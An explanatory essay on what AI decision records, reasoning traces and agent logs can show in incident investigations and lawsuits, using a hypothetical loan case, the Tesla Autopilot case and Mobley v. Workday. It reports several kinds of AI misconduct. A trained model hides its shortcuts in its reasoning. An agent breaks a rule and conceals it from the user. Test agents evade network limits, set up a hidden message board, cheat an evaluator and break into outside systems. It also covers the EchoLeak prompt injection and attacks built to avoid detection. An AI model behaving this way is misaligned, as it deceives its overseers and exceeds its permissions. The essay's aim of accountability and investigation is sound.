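*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning without any planted hint, so the problem is not limited to artificial tests that plant one. A model may answer yes when asked whether X is greater than Y, and yes again when asked whether Y is greater than X. Each answer can come with a sensible-looking argument, but something other than those arguments, perhaps a lean towards "yes", must be partly responsible for the answers.

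### Finding the sentence that mattered

Even if a trace contains the real reason, a reader still has to find it among everything else the model wrote. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a trace contributed. They cut the trace off before a step, had the model finish from that point 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same with the step included, and took the difference between the two counts as the step's importance.

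In one geometry problem, the model's written reasoning twice raised the possibility of an error, first in the problem setup and then in the coordinates of point A. The two steps look about equally important on the page, but the first did not change the chance that the model would reach its final answer, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. When the researchers asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered, the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell far short of what the data allowed. A model trained specially for the task did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer but poorly on those that ended in a right one.

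Often the reasoning steps could do little to improve the answer. When the smallest model used its extended thinking mode, 61% of its responses were more likely than not to end in the correct answer from the first step, and stayed that way throughout. Du's team tested small models on mathematics problems, so the figure for loan decisions could be very different. They do cite earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. This is somewhat reassuring for hard problems, but a model may not need to write anything to decide that a $15,000 loan is too large for an income of $5,200.

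The newest models probably need written reasoning less than earlier ones did. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without written reasoning, and that its reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Google also described Gemini 4 Argon as more challenging to monitor than its predecessors, but still found its reasoning legible and informative. Davies and Bearman want developers to report legibility and faithfulness as separate scores, alongside three other measures. None of the three leading US developers reports all five, so a lender choosing a model has no standard figure for how far to trust its written reasoning.

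### What happens when someone penalises the wording

Developers train models partly by rewarding good results and penalising bad ones. They also penalise shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which the penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

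The 61% fall was in the model's wording, not in the number of shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the fuller account from the model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in which signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same run. If those signs are treated as a rough count, for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. Anyone who tracked shortcuts by the model's wording would have thought they had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The 61% figure comes from a single small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other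 systems.

Pressure on what a model writes can make the record less informative without improving the decisions. A lender's lawyers could be a source of such pressure. They know that the traces may be discoverable, and they would not want one containing "the applicant is probably over 60" read aloud in court. They might ask the software company to train the model not to write such things, and the model could then still use age but no longer mention it. This is an inference from Google's run, which involved neither lawyers nor lending and did not test whether a model would conceal an applicant's age.

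The lawyers might prefer to add an instruction to the prompt, and some evidence suggests this could work. To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues used instructions to give Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, biases and in some cases to keep them out of its reasoning. Their paired comparisons still caught 85% of the hidden biases. The traces alone would have given a reader little to go on, but anyone with the full prompt could have read the instruction.

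### What a trace is still good for

A human loan officer's reasons have some of the same weaknesses. The lender's staff wrote the reason in the refusal letter after the decision, and the officer may not know how much the applicant's address or accent affected him. A trace at least comes before the answer and can influence it. It is also easier to test, because an investigator can change one sentence in an application and run both versions through a preserved model hundreds of times, whereas an officer would remember the first version. But the investigator can question the officer under oath about what he meant, while questioning the model only produces more text that may not show why it decided.

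An imperfect trace is worth keeping, partly because it may supply a lead, just as an investigator would keep the officer's account even though it might be incomplete. If the applicant's trace contains "an income of 5,200 dollars cannot support this loan", a reviewer knows within seconds where to look. She would still need the saved input to tell whether the data or the model was at fault.

A trace can also reveal a contradiction, even if it isn't faithful. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that received an unexpected reply from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the model restated a rule from its instructions and noted that it could comply by refusing. It then broke the rule and concealed this in its message to the user. A reviewer can establish all of this by comparing the instructions, the trace, the action and the message. The comparison doesn't show whether the reasoning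 caused the action, but it does rule out the possibility that the model lost track of the rule in a long prompt.

So a saved trace is good evidence of what the model wrote and, usually, of some of the information it had. It is weak evidence that a stated reason decided the case, and weaker evidence that an unstated factor played no part. A lender accused of discrimination would most like to use it for that last purpose. But a trace that discusses only debt and income does not clear the lender, since the model in the religion experiment usually produced that kind of trace when its decision flipped. A passing mention of religion also does not prove that religion caused a refusal.

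For this reason, researchers at Anthropic who investigate misbehaviour by AI models treat the written reasoning with caution. They also consider what alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs or when they altered the set-up. The lender could do the same with a disputed application if it had kept the model. Suppose it runs the application 100 times with the sentence about the applicant's religion and 100 times without it, and the model refuses 80 times with the sentence and 30 times without. The sentence clearly affects the outcome, even if none of the 200 traces mentions religion.

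## Finding faults and investigating incidents

The lender learns about only one applicant by running one application 200 times, but many faults affect a whole group of people, most of whom never complain. The dropped digit in the loan example could easily be such a fault.

### From one complaint to everyone affected

Suppose the lender scores about 400 applications a day. When the applicant complains, an analyst opens her record and finds the dropped digit. The error could be isolated, so the analyst searches for other applications where the income on the form differs from what the model received. Among the 40,000 applications from the past 100 days, the search finds 200 in which the model received exactly a tenth of the stated income.

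She then looks for what the 200 have in common. All of them came through the lender's phone app, and the earliest dates from a week when three things changed. The software company released scoring model 3.2, and the lender's engineers switched to prompt 14 and turned on a new version of the app for a small share of customers. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar gradual release in their mortgage chatbot scenario. The bank uses a *feature flag*, a switch that turns software on for chosen users, and its investigators need to know how engineers had set it. Without a record of that setting, our analyst would know that the app had changed but not which applicants were using the new version.

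The software company replaced version 3.2 less than three weeks later, but the wrong incomes continued, which is evidence that the model isn't the cause. To find which change is responsible, the analyst sends one saved application through a test copy of the system and swaps one part at a time. An income of 52,000 arrives intact with the old app and the new model, but becomes 5,200 with the new app and the old model. The new app writes the income as "52000.0", with one digit after the decimal point instead of the old app's two. The lender's import program removes the point and treats the last two digits as cents, so it reads 520000 as 5,200 dollars.

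Swapping one part at a time can fail to find a fault when changes interact. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Testing every combination of three changes takes 2³ = 8 runs, but ten changes would take 1,024. A company can find the cause more easily if it releases fewer changes at once and records each one separately.

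Next, the lender's engineers have to test a fix. Multiplying suspiciously low incomes by ten would make an applicant who really earns 5,200 dollars appear to earn 52,000. If the engineers correct the import program instead, they need to check that it reads both formats properly. A few days of saved inputs would be enough for that, and made-up applications might work just as well.

The analyst cannot find everyone affected without stored records, because nobody can recreate those records afterwards. If the lender deletes inputs after 60 days and the errors occurred at a steady rate, she can identify only 120 of the 200 people. The applicant who complained is among the missing 80, so the analyst would have to spot the fault in somebody else's application. She also needs the model versions that scored these people to work out who should have been approved. If 150 of the 200 were refused, and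 90 of those score 50 or more once she corrects their income, the lender would have to contact those 90 people, most of whom don't know that anything went wrong.

Other faults leave no such obvious mismatch. In Ojewale and colleagues' imagined hospital, clinicians had drafted their notes with the AI assistant in many of the cases where follow-up was delayed. The assistant might have left out recommendations, applied old templates too broadly or encouraged clinicians to rely on its default plans. It might also have had nothing to do with the delays. If clinicians use it for 80% of all visits, it would turn up in about 24 of 30 delayed cases even if it had no effect on them. Reviewers therefore need to compare the delayed cases with visits where nothing went wrong, which they couldn't do if the hospital had saved only the drafts people complained about.

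### When an agent does harm

An AI agent can do harm through a long series of actions, and the cause may lie many steps before the damage. In 2025, security researchers found that they could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and files, reveal confidential data by sending the user an email containing hidden instructions. The user didn't have to do anything. This is a *prompt injection*, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to read. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, after the researchers reported it.

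Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak to illustrate a framework for investigating agents, which they adapted from methods used in aviation and other safety-critical industries. It covers three kinds of cause:

- *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, and stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training, its standing instructions and its *scaffolding*, the code that connects the model to its tools. Copilot's scaffolding did not catch the malicious email or stop the confidential data from leaving.
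- *Contextual factors* are the circumstances of a particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool that fails or a misleading web page. Here, an outsider could put text into an inbox that Copilot could read.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. (The researchers don't assume that it has a human-like mind.) Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

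Microsoft may know which of those two mistakes Copilot made, but outsiders cannot tell from public information. The difference matters for the repair, because clearer labels on outside text might help if Copilot confused the two sources but would do little if it recognised a malicious command and still obeyed it. To identify the mistake, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its outputs. To judge whether the repair was adequate, they would also need the documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after it.

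An AI agent can make several cognitive errors in sequence. Ezell and colleagues imagine a coding agent that adds card payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and plan to duplicate it, fail to understand that subscribers need repeat billing, decide to build its own card form instead of using a safer ready-made one, and then leave out error handling. An investigator who saw only the finished website could list its defects but would struggle to tell which ones arose because the agent overlooked something.

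The researchers want developers and deployers to keep complete inputs and outputs for every component by default, including the scaffolding, and to record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. An incident report could contain a redacted version, with the full logs available to investigators on request. Logs alone can still miss relevant information. If an agent works in a web browser, for example, snapshots of its session may not show whether the user or the agent had accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

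They accept that storage costs and privacy limit how long companies can keep these records, and suggest a short default period that a company extends when an incident needs investigation. For riskier uses, such as helping people make financial decisions, they suggest a longer period from the start. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers had agreements under which it stored nothing by default. Under the 30-day default, if a harm took five weeks to surface, investigators would no longer have the conversation that caused it.

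Attacks can take much longer than that to surface. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ask for the agent's whole *trajectory*, meaning everything it read, wrote and did on the way to the incident. Their September paper on security incidents, *Beyond Predictable Paths*, draws on 23 experts. The trajectory includes every read from and write to the agent's stored memory. It also includes the agent's *context*, all the text available to the model at each step, which may disappear when the run ends. Suppose an attacker plants a false note in the agent's memory in January and the agent acts on it in September. A deployer that kept logs only for the six-month minimum set by the EU's AI Act would have deleted the entry that explained the attack.

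Pustozerova and colleagues also want reports to separate what an agent was able to do from what it did. An agent may have access to twenty tools but use only two. Its designers may have required a person to approve each payment, while the user had authorised it to continue without asking. The report should also record whether the agent acted with a particular user's permissions or its own, and who passed it the task. This information lets an investigator distinguish a malicious tool from a sound one that a compromised agent misused.

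Even a complete trajectory may not reveal a faulty part, because harm can come from how components interact even when each one works as its designers expected. Pustozerova and colleagues also leave open how much activity a log needs to cover before and after an incident.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla had detailed data about a fatal crash but told the victims' lawyers for more than a year that it didn't. The case concerns driver assistance rather than a consequential decision like a lender's, but the problem of finding the record is much the same.

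On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

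After a crash, a Tesla normally compiles a *snapshot* of data from its systems and sends it to the company, which can use it to make an annotated video of what the car detected and planned. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the video in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it had found forward-facing camera footage and diagnostic logs but no snapshot. It had searched one index for the identifier of the car's Autopilot computer and another for the identifier of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. At a hearing in May 2024, it still said it had no more log data to hand over.

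In fact, the snapshot had reached Tesla's servers almost immediately. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation, that the servers sent the car a confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. The contents of a file marked for deletion usually stay in place until the computer overwrites them, so the data could survive if the computer wasn't used much.

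The snapshot was nearly lost. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching the computer on could have started a software update and overwritten the snapshot.

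The computers then stayed with the Florida Highway Patrol until the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Tesla proposed turning on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known online as greentheonly, whom the plaintiffs had hired for his experience with damaged Teslas, strongly objected. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to examine the data. That October, he opened a *forensic copy*, an exact duplicate of the computer's storage, and within minutes found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received it.

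In the video he made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that separate radar data, which Tesla had also been late to produce, showed the first detection at more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds away.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts both sides agreed on. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither warned McGee about them nor applied its emergency brakes. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake, because he was using the accelerator to exceed the system's 45-mile-an-hour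 limit. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before impact, and the car gave no cause. Even with the snapshot, the two sides still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency braking.

Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the data was "amazingly helpful" to the company because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, which is about 11 seconds at that speed. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the same data showed that the car failed to warn its driver that the road was ending. Both could be right. In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School (2025). The verdict against Tesla came to $243 million, including punitive damages.

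In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, filed a brief supporting the company, as did a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

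Tesla had failed to find its own data, and the plaintiffs accused it of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Tesla's lawyer told the Post that the company had been "clumsy" but not dishonest. Before the trial, Bloom had found too little evidence that Tesla acted deliberately. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data, but refused to declare them the winners by default. If her finding was right, Tesla could have avoided the dispute by searching more carefully.

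The plaintiffs were also lucky that the police had kept the computers for five years and that a specialist could still read them. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he couldn't extract the data if the same crash happened today.

A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told the Post that the dispute over the missing data had probably influenced the jury, so the verdict isn't a clean measure of how useful the data was. There is little measured evidence that better logs shorten or improve investigations. Ezell and colleagues and Pustozerova and colleagues base their lists on reasoning, past incidents and expert opinion, and neither tests whether investigators who have the listed records do better. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, include auditability among ten principles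 for managing agents but warn that the evidence behind the ten varies considerably in maturity. The test on saved trading-strategy runs comes closer to measuring whether better records help, but it did not involve a real incident or a human investigator. A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could plant the same fault in two copies of a system, give one team of engineers full records and another team ordinary logs, and time them.

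### Logs that nobody reads

A sceptic could reply that companies already collect more logs than anyone looks at. McGee's driving record supports this. In the three months he owned the car, Autopilot gave him 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, many less than ten minutes apart. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash he had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla had recorded all this, but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the system.

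In a similar incident between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a UN scientific panel, write that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

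For about two months, OpenAI's problem was interpreting what its engineers had seen. The later audit revealed how far the agents had gone, but investigators can't tell from a record of network traffic why the agents behaved that way. For that, they would need information about the system factors in Ezell and colleagues' framework, such as what the training had rewarded.

A log that nobody reads at the time can still be useful later. Because Anthropic had kept transcripts of its own tests, it was able to scan about 141,000 of them after OpenAI disclosed the incident. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

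Companies can also read a random sample of records. The lender's dropped digit affected 1 application in 200. If a reviewer reads 100 records chosen at random, the chance that at least one contains the fault is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 300 records, it rises to 78%. To notice the fault, she would also have to compare the two income figures, which a tired reviewer might not do. Sampling is better suited to common problems, such as loan officers who approve every refusal in a few seconds.

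An automatic alert that compared the two incomes would have caught the dropped digit on its first day, but somebody has to think of that comparison in advance. Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on the result. McGee's car warned him repeatedly, but there was no rule for dealing with a driver who kept collecting strikeouts. Too many alerts create the same problem as too many logs. If the lender had ten rules and each flagged 2% of its 400 daily applications, staff would have up to 80 cases to check every day.

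Alerts about agents' actions are harder to write. A log may record that an agent clicked on a certain region of a web page, but a reviewer needs to know that it clicked "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues say that translating one into the other is difficult, and list automatic detection of agent incidents as an unsolved research problem. They also warn that an attacker who knows what triggers a report can design an attack to avoid it. Random sampling offers some protection because the attacker can't know which runs a person will read.

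## Using records to challenge a decision

A record alone is of little use to the loan applicant. She also needs somebody who can make the lender explain the refusal and who can act if the explanation is poor. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as this kind of relationship in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the lender is the actor, and the forum could be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman.

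A record helps the forum question the lender and judge its decision. Without one, a judge who asks why the lender refused an applicant will hear only what the officer remembers of 40 seconds' work several months earlier. But if nobody can make the lender respond, the applicant could obtain her record, use it to prove that the income of 5,200 is wrong, and complain, yet still not get the loan.

Occasionally a forum can act without a full record. The Houston school district used scores from a private company's software to help decide which teachers to dismiss, and the company kept its method secret even from the district. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He did not order the company to reveal its method, and wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy. The district then agreed to stop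 using unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers. The teachers' argument worked because a school district, as a public body, owes its employees due process under the US Constitution. A private lender doesn't owe its applicants that, so our applicant would have to prove what happened.

### Needing the evidence to ask for the evidence

Suppose a woman who was refused a loan suspects that the lender's system treats women worse than men. She asks for other applicants' records, and the lender objects that one refusal is no reason to open thousands of files. A higher refusal rate for women would be a good reason, but she could find that only by reading the files.

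*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) argues that a circular requirement decides many lawsuits about AI before they reach trial. A claimant cannot justify her request for evidence without information the company holds, and the company doesn't have to provide that information until she justifies her request. The paper calls this the "privatization of proof", because a private party controls the evidence and can also demand reasons that the claimant could only get from that evidence.

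Companies' objections can be sorted into two groups, which match the two limits on US discovery, relevance and proportionality. The first group denies that the claimant needs the material. The company may argue that a general description of its method is enough, that its own tests already show the system works, or that a human made the decision and the software played a minor part. The insurers State Farm and UnitedHealth have used the last argument, as has the Canadian immigration department about its Chinook software. The second group concerns the harm or burden of disclosure, whether or not the claimant needs the material. The company may cite trade secrets, the amount of work involved, or the privacy of other people, which OpenAI cited when *The New York Times* sought its users' chats.

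The researchers gathered their cases from a casebook, news reports, legal databases and their own knowledge, so the cases are better evidence of how companies argue than of how often they win. Some claimants also persuade a court to let their case proceed. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, had applied for more than a hundred jobs through its software. He himself had evidence that one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2024 the judge treated the speed and pattern of his rejections as plausible signs of automated screening and let the main claims proceed.

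Even a claimant who wins access may be unable to use it. Cen and colleagues list seven things that companies usually have and claimants usually lack:

| What the company has | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Model | A working copy of scoring model 3.2 |
| Data | The past loans used to train it |
| Documentation | Test results, and the reasons for the cut-off of 50 |
| Logs | What the system did with other applicants |
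| Expertise | People who know which results look wrong |
| Compute | Machines to run thousands of test applications |
| Infrastructure | Software to prepare those applications and compare the results |

People arguing about access mostly discuss the first four. A claimant with all four still needs the other three, and expertise can be especially hard to secure. In a lawsuit over MiDAS, a Michigan system used to accuse people of unemployment fraud, the claimants found a specialist in auditing algorithms, but the court barred him from testifying because their lawyers had presented him as a rebuttal witness and had not filed the report required for his kind of evidence.

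### A test for judges

Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. If the software company won't release its model, the applicant's expert might learn as much by sending it test applications through a supervised connection. If the company won't allow that, a large set of saved inputs and scores might be enough. A judge can then ask what the applicant needs to test her claim, and leave the company some choice about how to provide it. The researchers turn this into a three-part test.

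The first part compares the evidence each side has. The judge stops there if the claimant could already prove her case, or if she couldn't prove it even with all the company's evidence.

In the second part, the judge works out the least access that would let her reproduce the basis of her claim. For the applicant, that might be the ability to query version 3.2 with the lender's settings, plus an anonymised sample of 2,000 applications. Whatever she actually requests must offer at least as much benefit for its risk:

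benefit of request ÷ risk of request ≥ benefit of minimum ÷ risk of minimum

Benefit means what she would have to spend to get equivalent access herself, and risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the minimum would cost her 300,000 dollars to recreate and carries a 1% chance of a 3-million-dollar loss. The risk is 30,000 dollars, so the ratio of benefit to risk is 10. Adding the officers' actions on the same 2,000 applications raises the benefit to 360,000 dollars and the risk to 32,000. The ratio is now 11.25, so the request passes. A request for the source code and the whole model might be worth 2 million dollars to her but carry a 20% chance of a 5-million-dollar loss. Its ratio is 2, so it fails.

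In the third part, the company may offer a substitute, such as a secure room or a neutral expert, if it serves her purpose equally well and keeps the ratio at least as high. The company could even let the court assume that the hidden evidence would have hurt the company's case.

The test rightly treats trade secrecy as a risk to be weighed rather than a conclusive objection. Its measure of benefit is less sound, because it uses replacement cost. Two sets of data that are equally expensive to recreate count equally, even if one would settle the case and the other is nearly useless. The researchers reply that nobody can know in advance how much a piece of evidence will help, and that the third part of the test limits excessive requests. The first part also remains partly circular, since applicants may need evidence to get evidence. In the researchers' hiring example, the rejected woman passes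 because she already has some evidence that the system screens out people like her, whereas our applicant has only a refusal letter.

### TrueAllele and Loomis

The best count of how courts handle such requests comes from criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples containing material from several people. It reports a likelihood ratio, where 1,000 means that the DNA evidence is a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he didn't. Defendants have repeatedly asked for the program's source code to check for mistakes. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the two sides disputed access to the code, and in 21 of them the court declined to order disclosure.

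The legal standard made little visible difference. Courts that ask whether scientists generally accept a method refused in 12 of 13 cases. Courts that also consider whether it is testable, a standard that sounds more favourable to defendants, refused in 3 of 4. Courts in Georgia and Virginia, which have their own standards, refused in 6 of 7.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a California appeals court in 2015 reversed an order to disclose TrueAllele's code. The defence expert had used patents and published articles to describe the program's method accurately, and the court treated her understanding as a sign that she didn't need the code. The court also relied on published tests of the program, although its developer, Mark Perlin, had produced much of that evidence and had a financial interest in the result.

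A New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *State v. Pickett* in 2021. It found that the developer's company or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that all the studies the prosecution cited were older than the version used in the case. The company had offered to let the defense expert read the code, but only at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with handwritten notes and an automatic liability of $1 million for a breach. The court found that these terms made real review impossible and ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it.

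The defence in *Pickett* could also justify access to the code by pointing to a real hidden error in comparable software, which had come to light only through an earlier lawsuit. A federal court had ordered disclosure of the code for FST, a similar DNA program, and reviewers found that it silently left out some of the genetic data. This omission could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty, and nobody could have learned of it from the published method. The defence made an argument of this kind in all three cases where courts granted access to TrueAllele's code, which fits the researchers' account well.

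*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned a defendant's access to the method behind his risk scores. A Wisconsin court had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis could see his scores and the answers and criminal history used to calculate them, but not how the program weighed that information. The state's supreme court held that this access was enough for due process. It required future reports to warn judges about the program's secrecy and limits, but did not order disclosure of the method.

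With the access Loomis had, our applicant would find the dropped digit at once, because she would see the wrong income among her inputs. But she couldn't tell whether the model weighed a correct income unfairly. Whether a partial record is enough therefore depends on the kind of fault a claimant suspects.

### How far source code cases apply to logs

An applicant asking for her decision record would face a weaker trade secret objection than defendants who asked for TrueAllele's source code, and she could show relevance more easily. Source code contains the developer's general method, which competitors would like to have, whereas a record of one refused loan mostly contains facts about the applicant. The defendants also had to fit their requests into hearings about whether scientific evidence was admissible, while she would be using civil discovery. The 21 refusals therefore don't show that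 she has a one-in-eight chance of getting her record.

Other cases in the collection suggest that courts order records more readily than code. People with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over a program that cut their care budgets. They obtained the program's training data, the weight of each factor, and every participant's inputs and outputs. In 2016, a federal court found the program unconstitutional as it stood. In the Michigan fraud litigation, a state agency cited privacy to withhold a list of about 44,000 affected people, but the court ordered the agency to produce it. These are only two cases, and both involved public agencies.

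Code may also be less useful than it sounds. In the Houston case, the teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could but still couldn't reproduce the scores. Each teacher's score depended on the results of other teachers and their students, so he would have needed their data as well.

In some ways logs are harder to get than source code. A company normally keeps its source code because it needs it, but may delete its logs on schedule. A request for other people's records also raises privacy problems that a request for code doesn't. And sometimes nobody made the record. The Idaho claimants asked for the results of any tests for accuracy and bias, and learned that the state had never run any.

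### Who holds the evidence in Mobley v. Workday

Mobley's lawsuit is about records more than code, and the two sides have fought over those records since 2025. His lawyers wanted "applicant flow data" (who applied, how the software scored them and what happened next) so they could calculate whether older, Black or disabled applicants fared worse. According to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), a May order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Workday answered that it didn't own the data and that handing it over might break privacy laws. The judge asked both sides for fuller arguments.

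The lawyers also asked for the data Workday had used to evaluate its main screening tool. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", and that no evaluation data existed. The plaintiffs pointed to a fact sheet in which Workday said it had tested the tool for bias. Cen and colleagues report that the court accepted Workday's answer without further inquiry, and they worry that a ruling like this rewards companies for not testing.

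Workday offered substitutes, including the data used to train one of its models to recognise skills. That data was a poor substitute because an analyst could use it to study what the model had learned from, but not to count how many people over 40 the model had ranked low.

Workday did not cause all of the delay. In January 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not sent any of them a *subpoena*, a court-backed demand that can reach people outside the lawsuit. They had also never filed the fuller arguments about the applicant data. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI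 Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reported that the lawyers disputed her account of the delays and said they were talking to other firms about joining the case. A claimant with few resources may miss evidence she had a right to demand, and to outsiders this looks much like the company refusing to provide it.

On 29 May 2026, the magistrate judge refused to compel Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, on the ground that Workday did not control it. Workday's contract states that each customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its own content, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). The contract let Workday release a customer's data if a court ordered it to, but Maatman and colleagues explain that the judge did not count this as control, since Workday had no legal right to obtain the data whenever it wanted. The plaintiffs' lawyers had already subpoenaed employers,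 but some responded by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge encouraged everyone involved to resolve the problem together.

So a claimant can be unable to get records, even when they are on known servers, because the party she sued doesn't control them. The loan applicant could face the reverse problem if she sues only the lender, because the files on version 3.2 belong to a software company outside the lawsuit, and the lender may have no right to them either. Sharma recommends that companies specify in their contracts who creates, controls, keeps and must produce each type of record. Such a contract would help an applicant only if the lender had agreed to it before she complained.

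The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up legal privilege over its bias tests by advertising them in its fact sheet. The judge disagreed, because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed. A company may therefore be able to tell customers that it tests for bias and still keep the results from a court.

Missing records now matter to the outcome of the age-discrimination case against Workday. More than 15,000 people have joined the group bringing the case, which Workday wants to break up. Bot Mutiny reports that in its filings of 10 November 2026, Workday criticised the plaintiffs' expert for not analysing age, but also said that the discovery data contains no ages. Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she rules that each person must first prove that the software scored them, people who can't get an employer's records may have to drop out even if it did. Some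 legal rules avoid this by presuming against the party that should have had the records.

### What a European applicant can demand

In the EU, the applicant could begin without a lawsuit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to a copy of the personal data the lender holds about her, normally within a month and without giving a reason. If the lender still has the records, her copy should include the income of 5,200 and the score of 41, so she could find the dropped digit herself. She would then avoid the circle that Cen and colleagues describe, at least for her own data.

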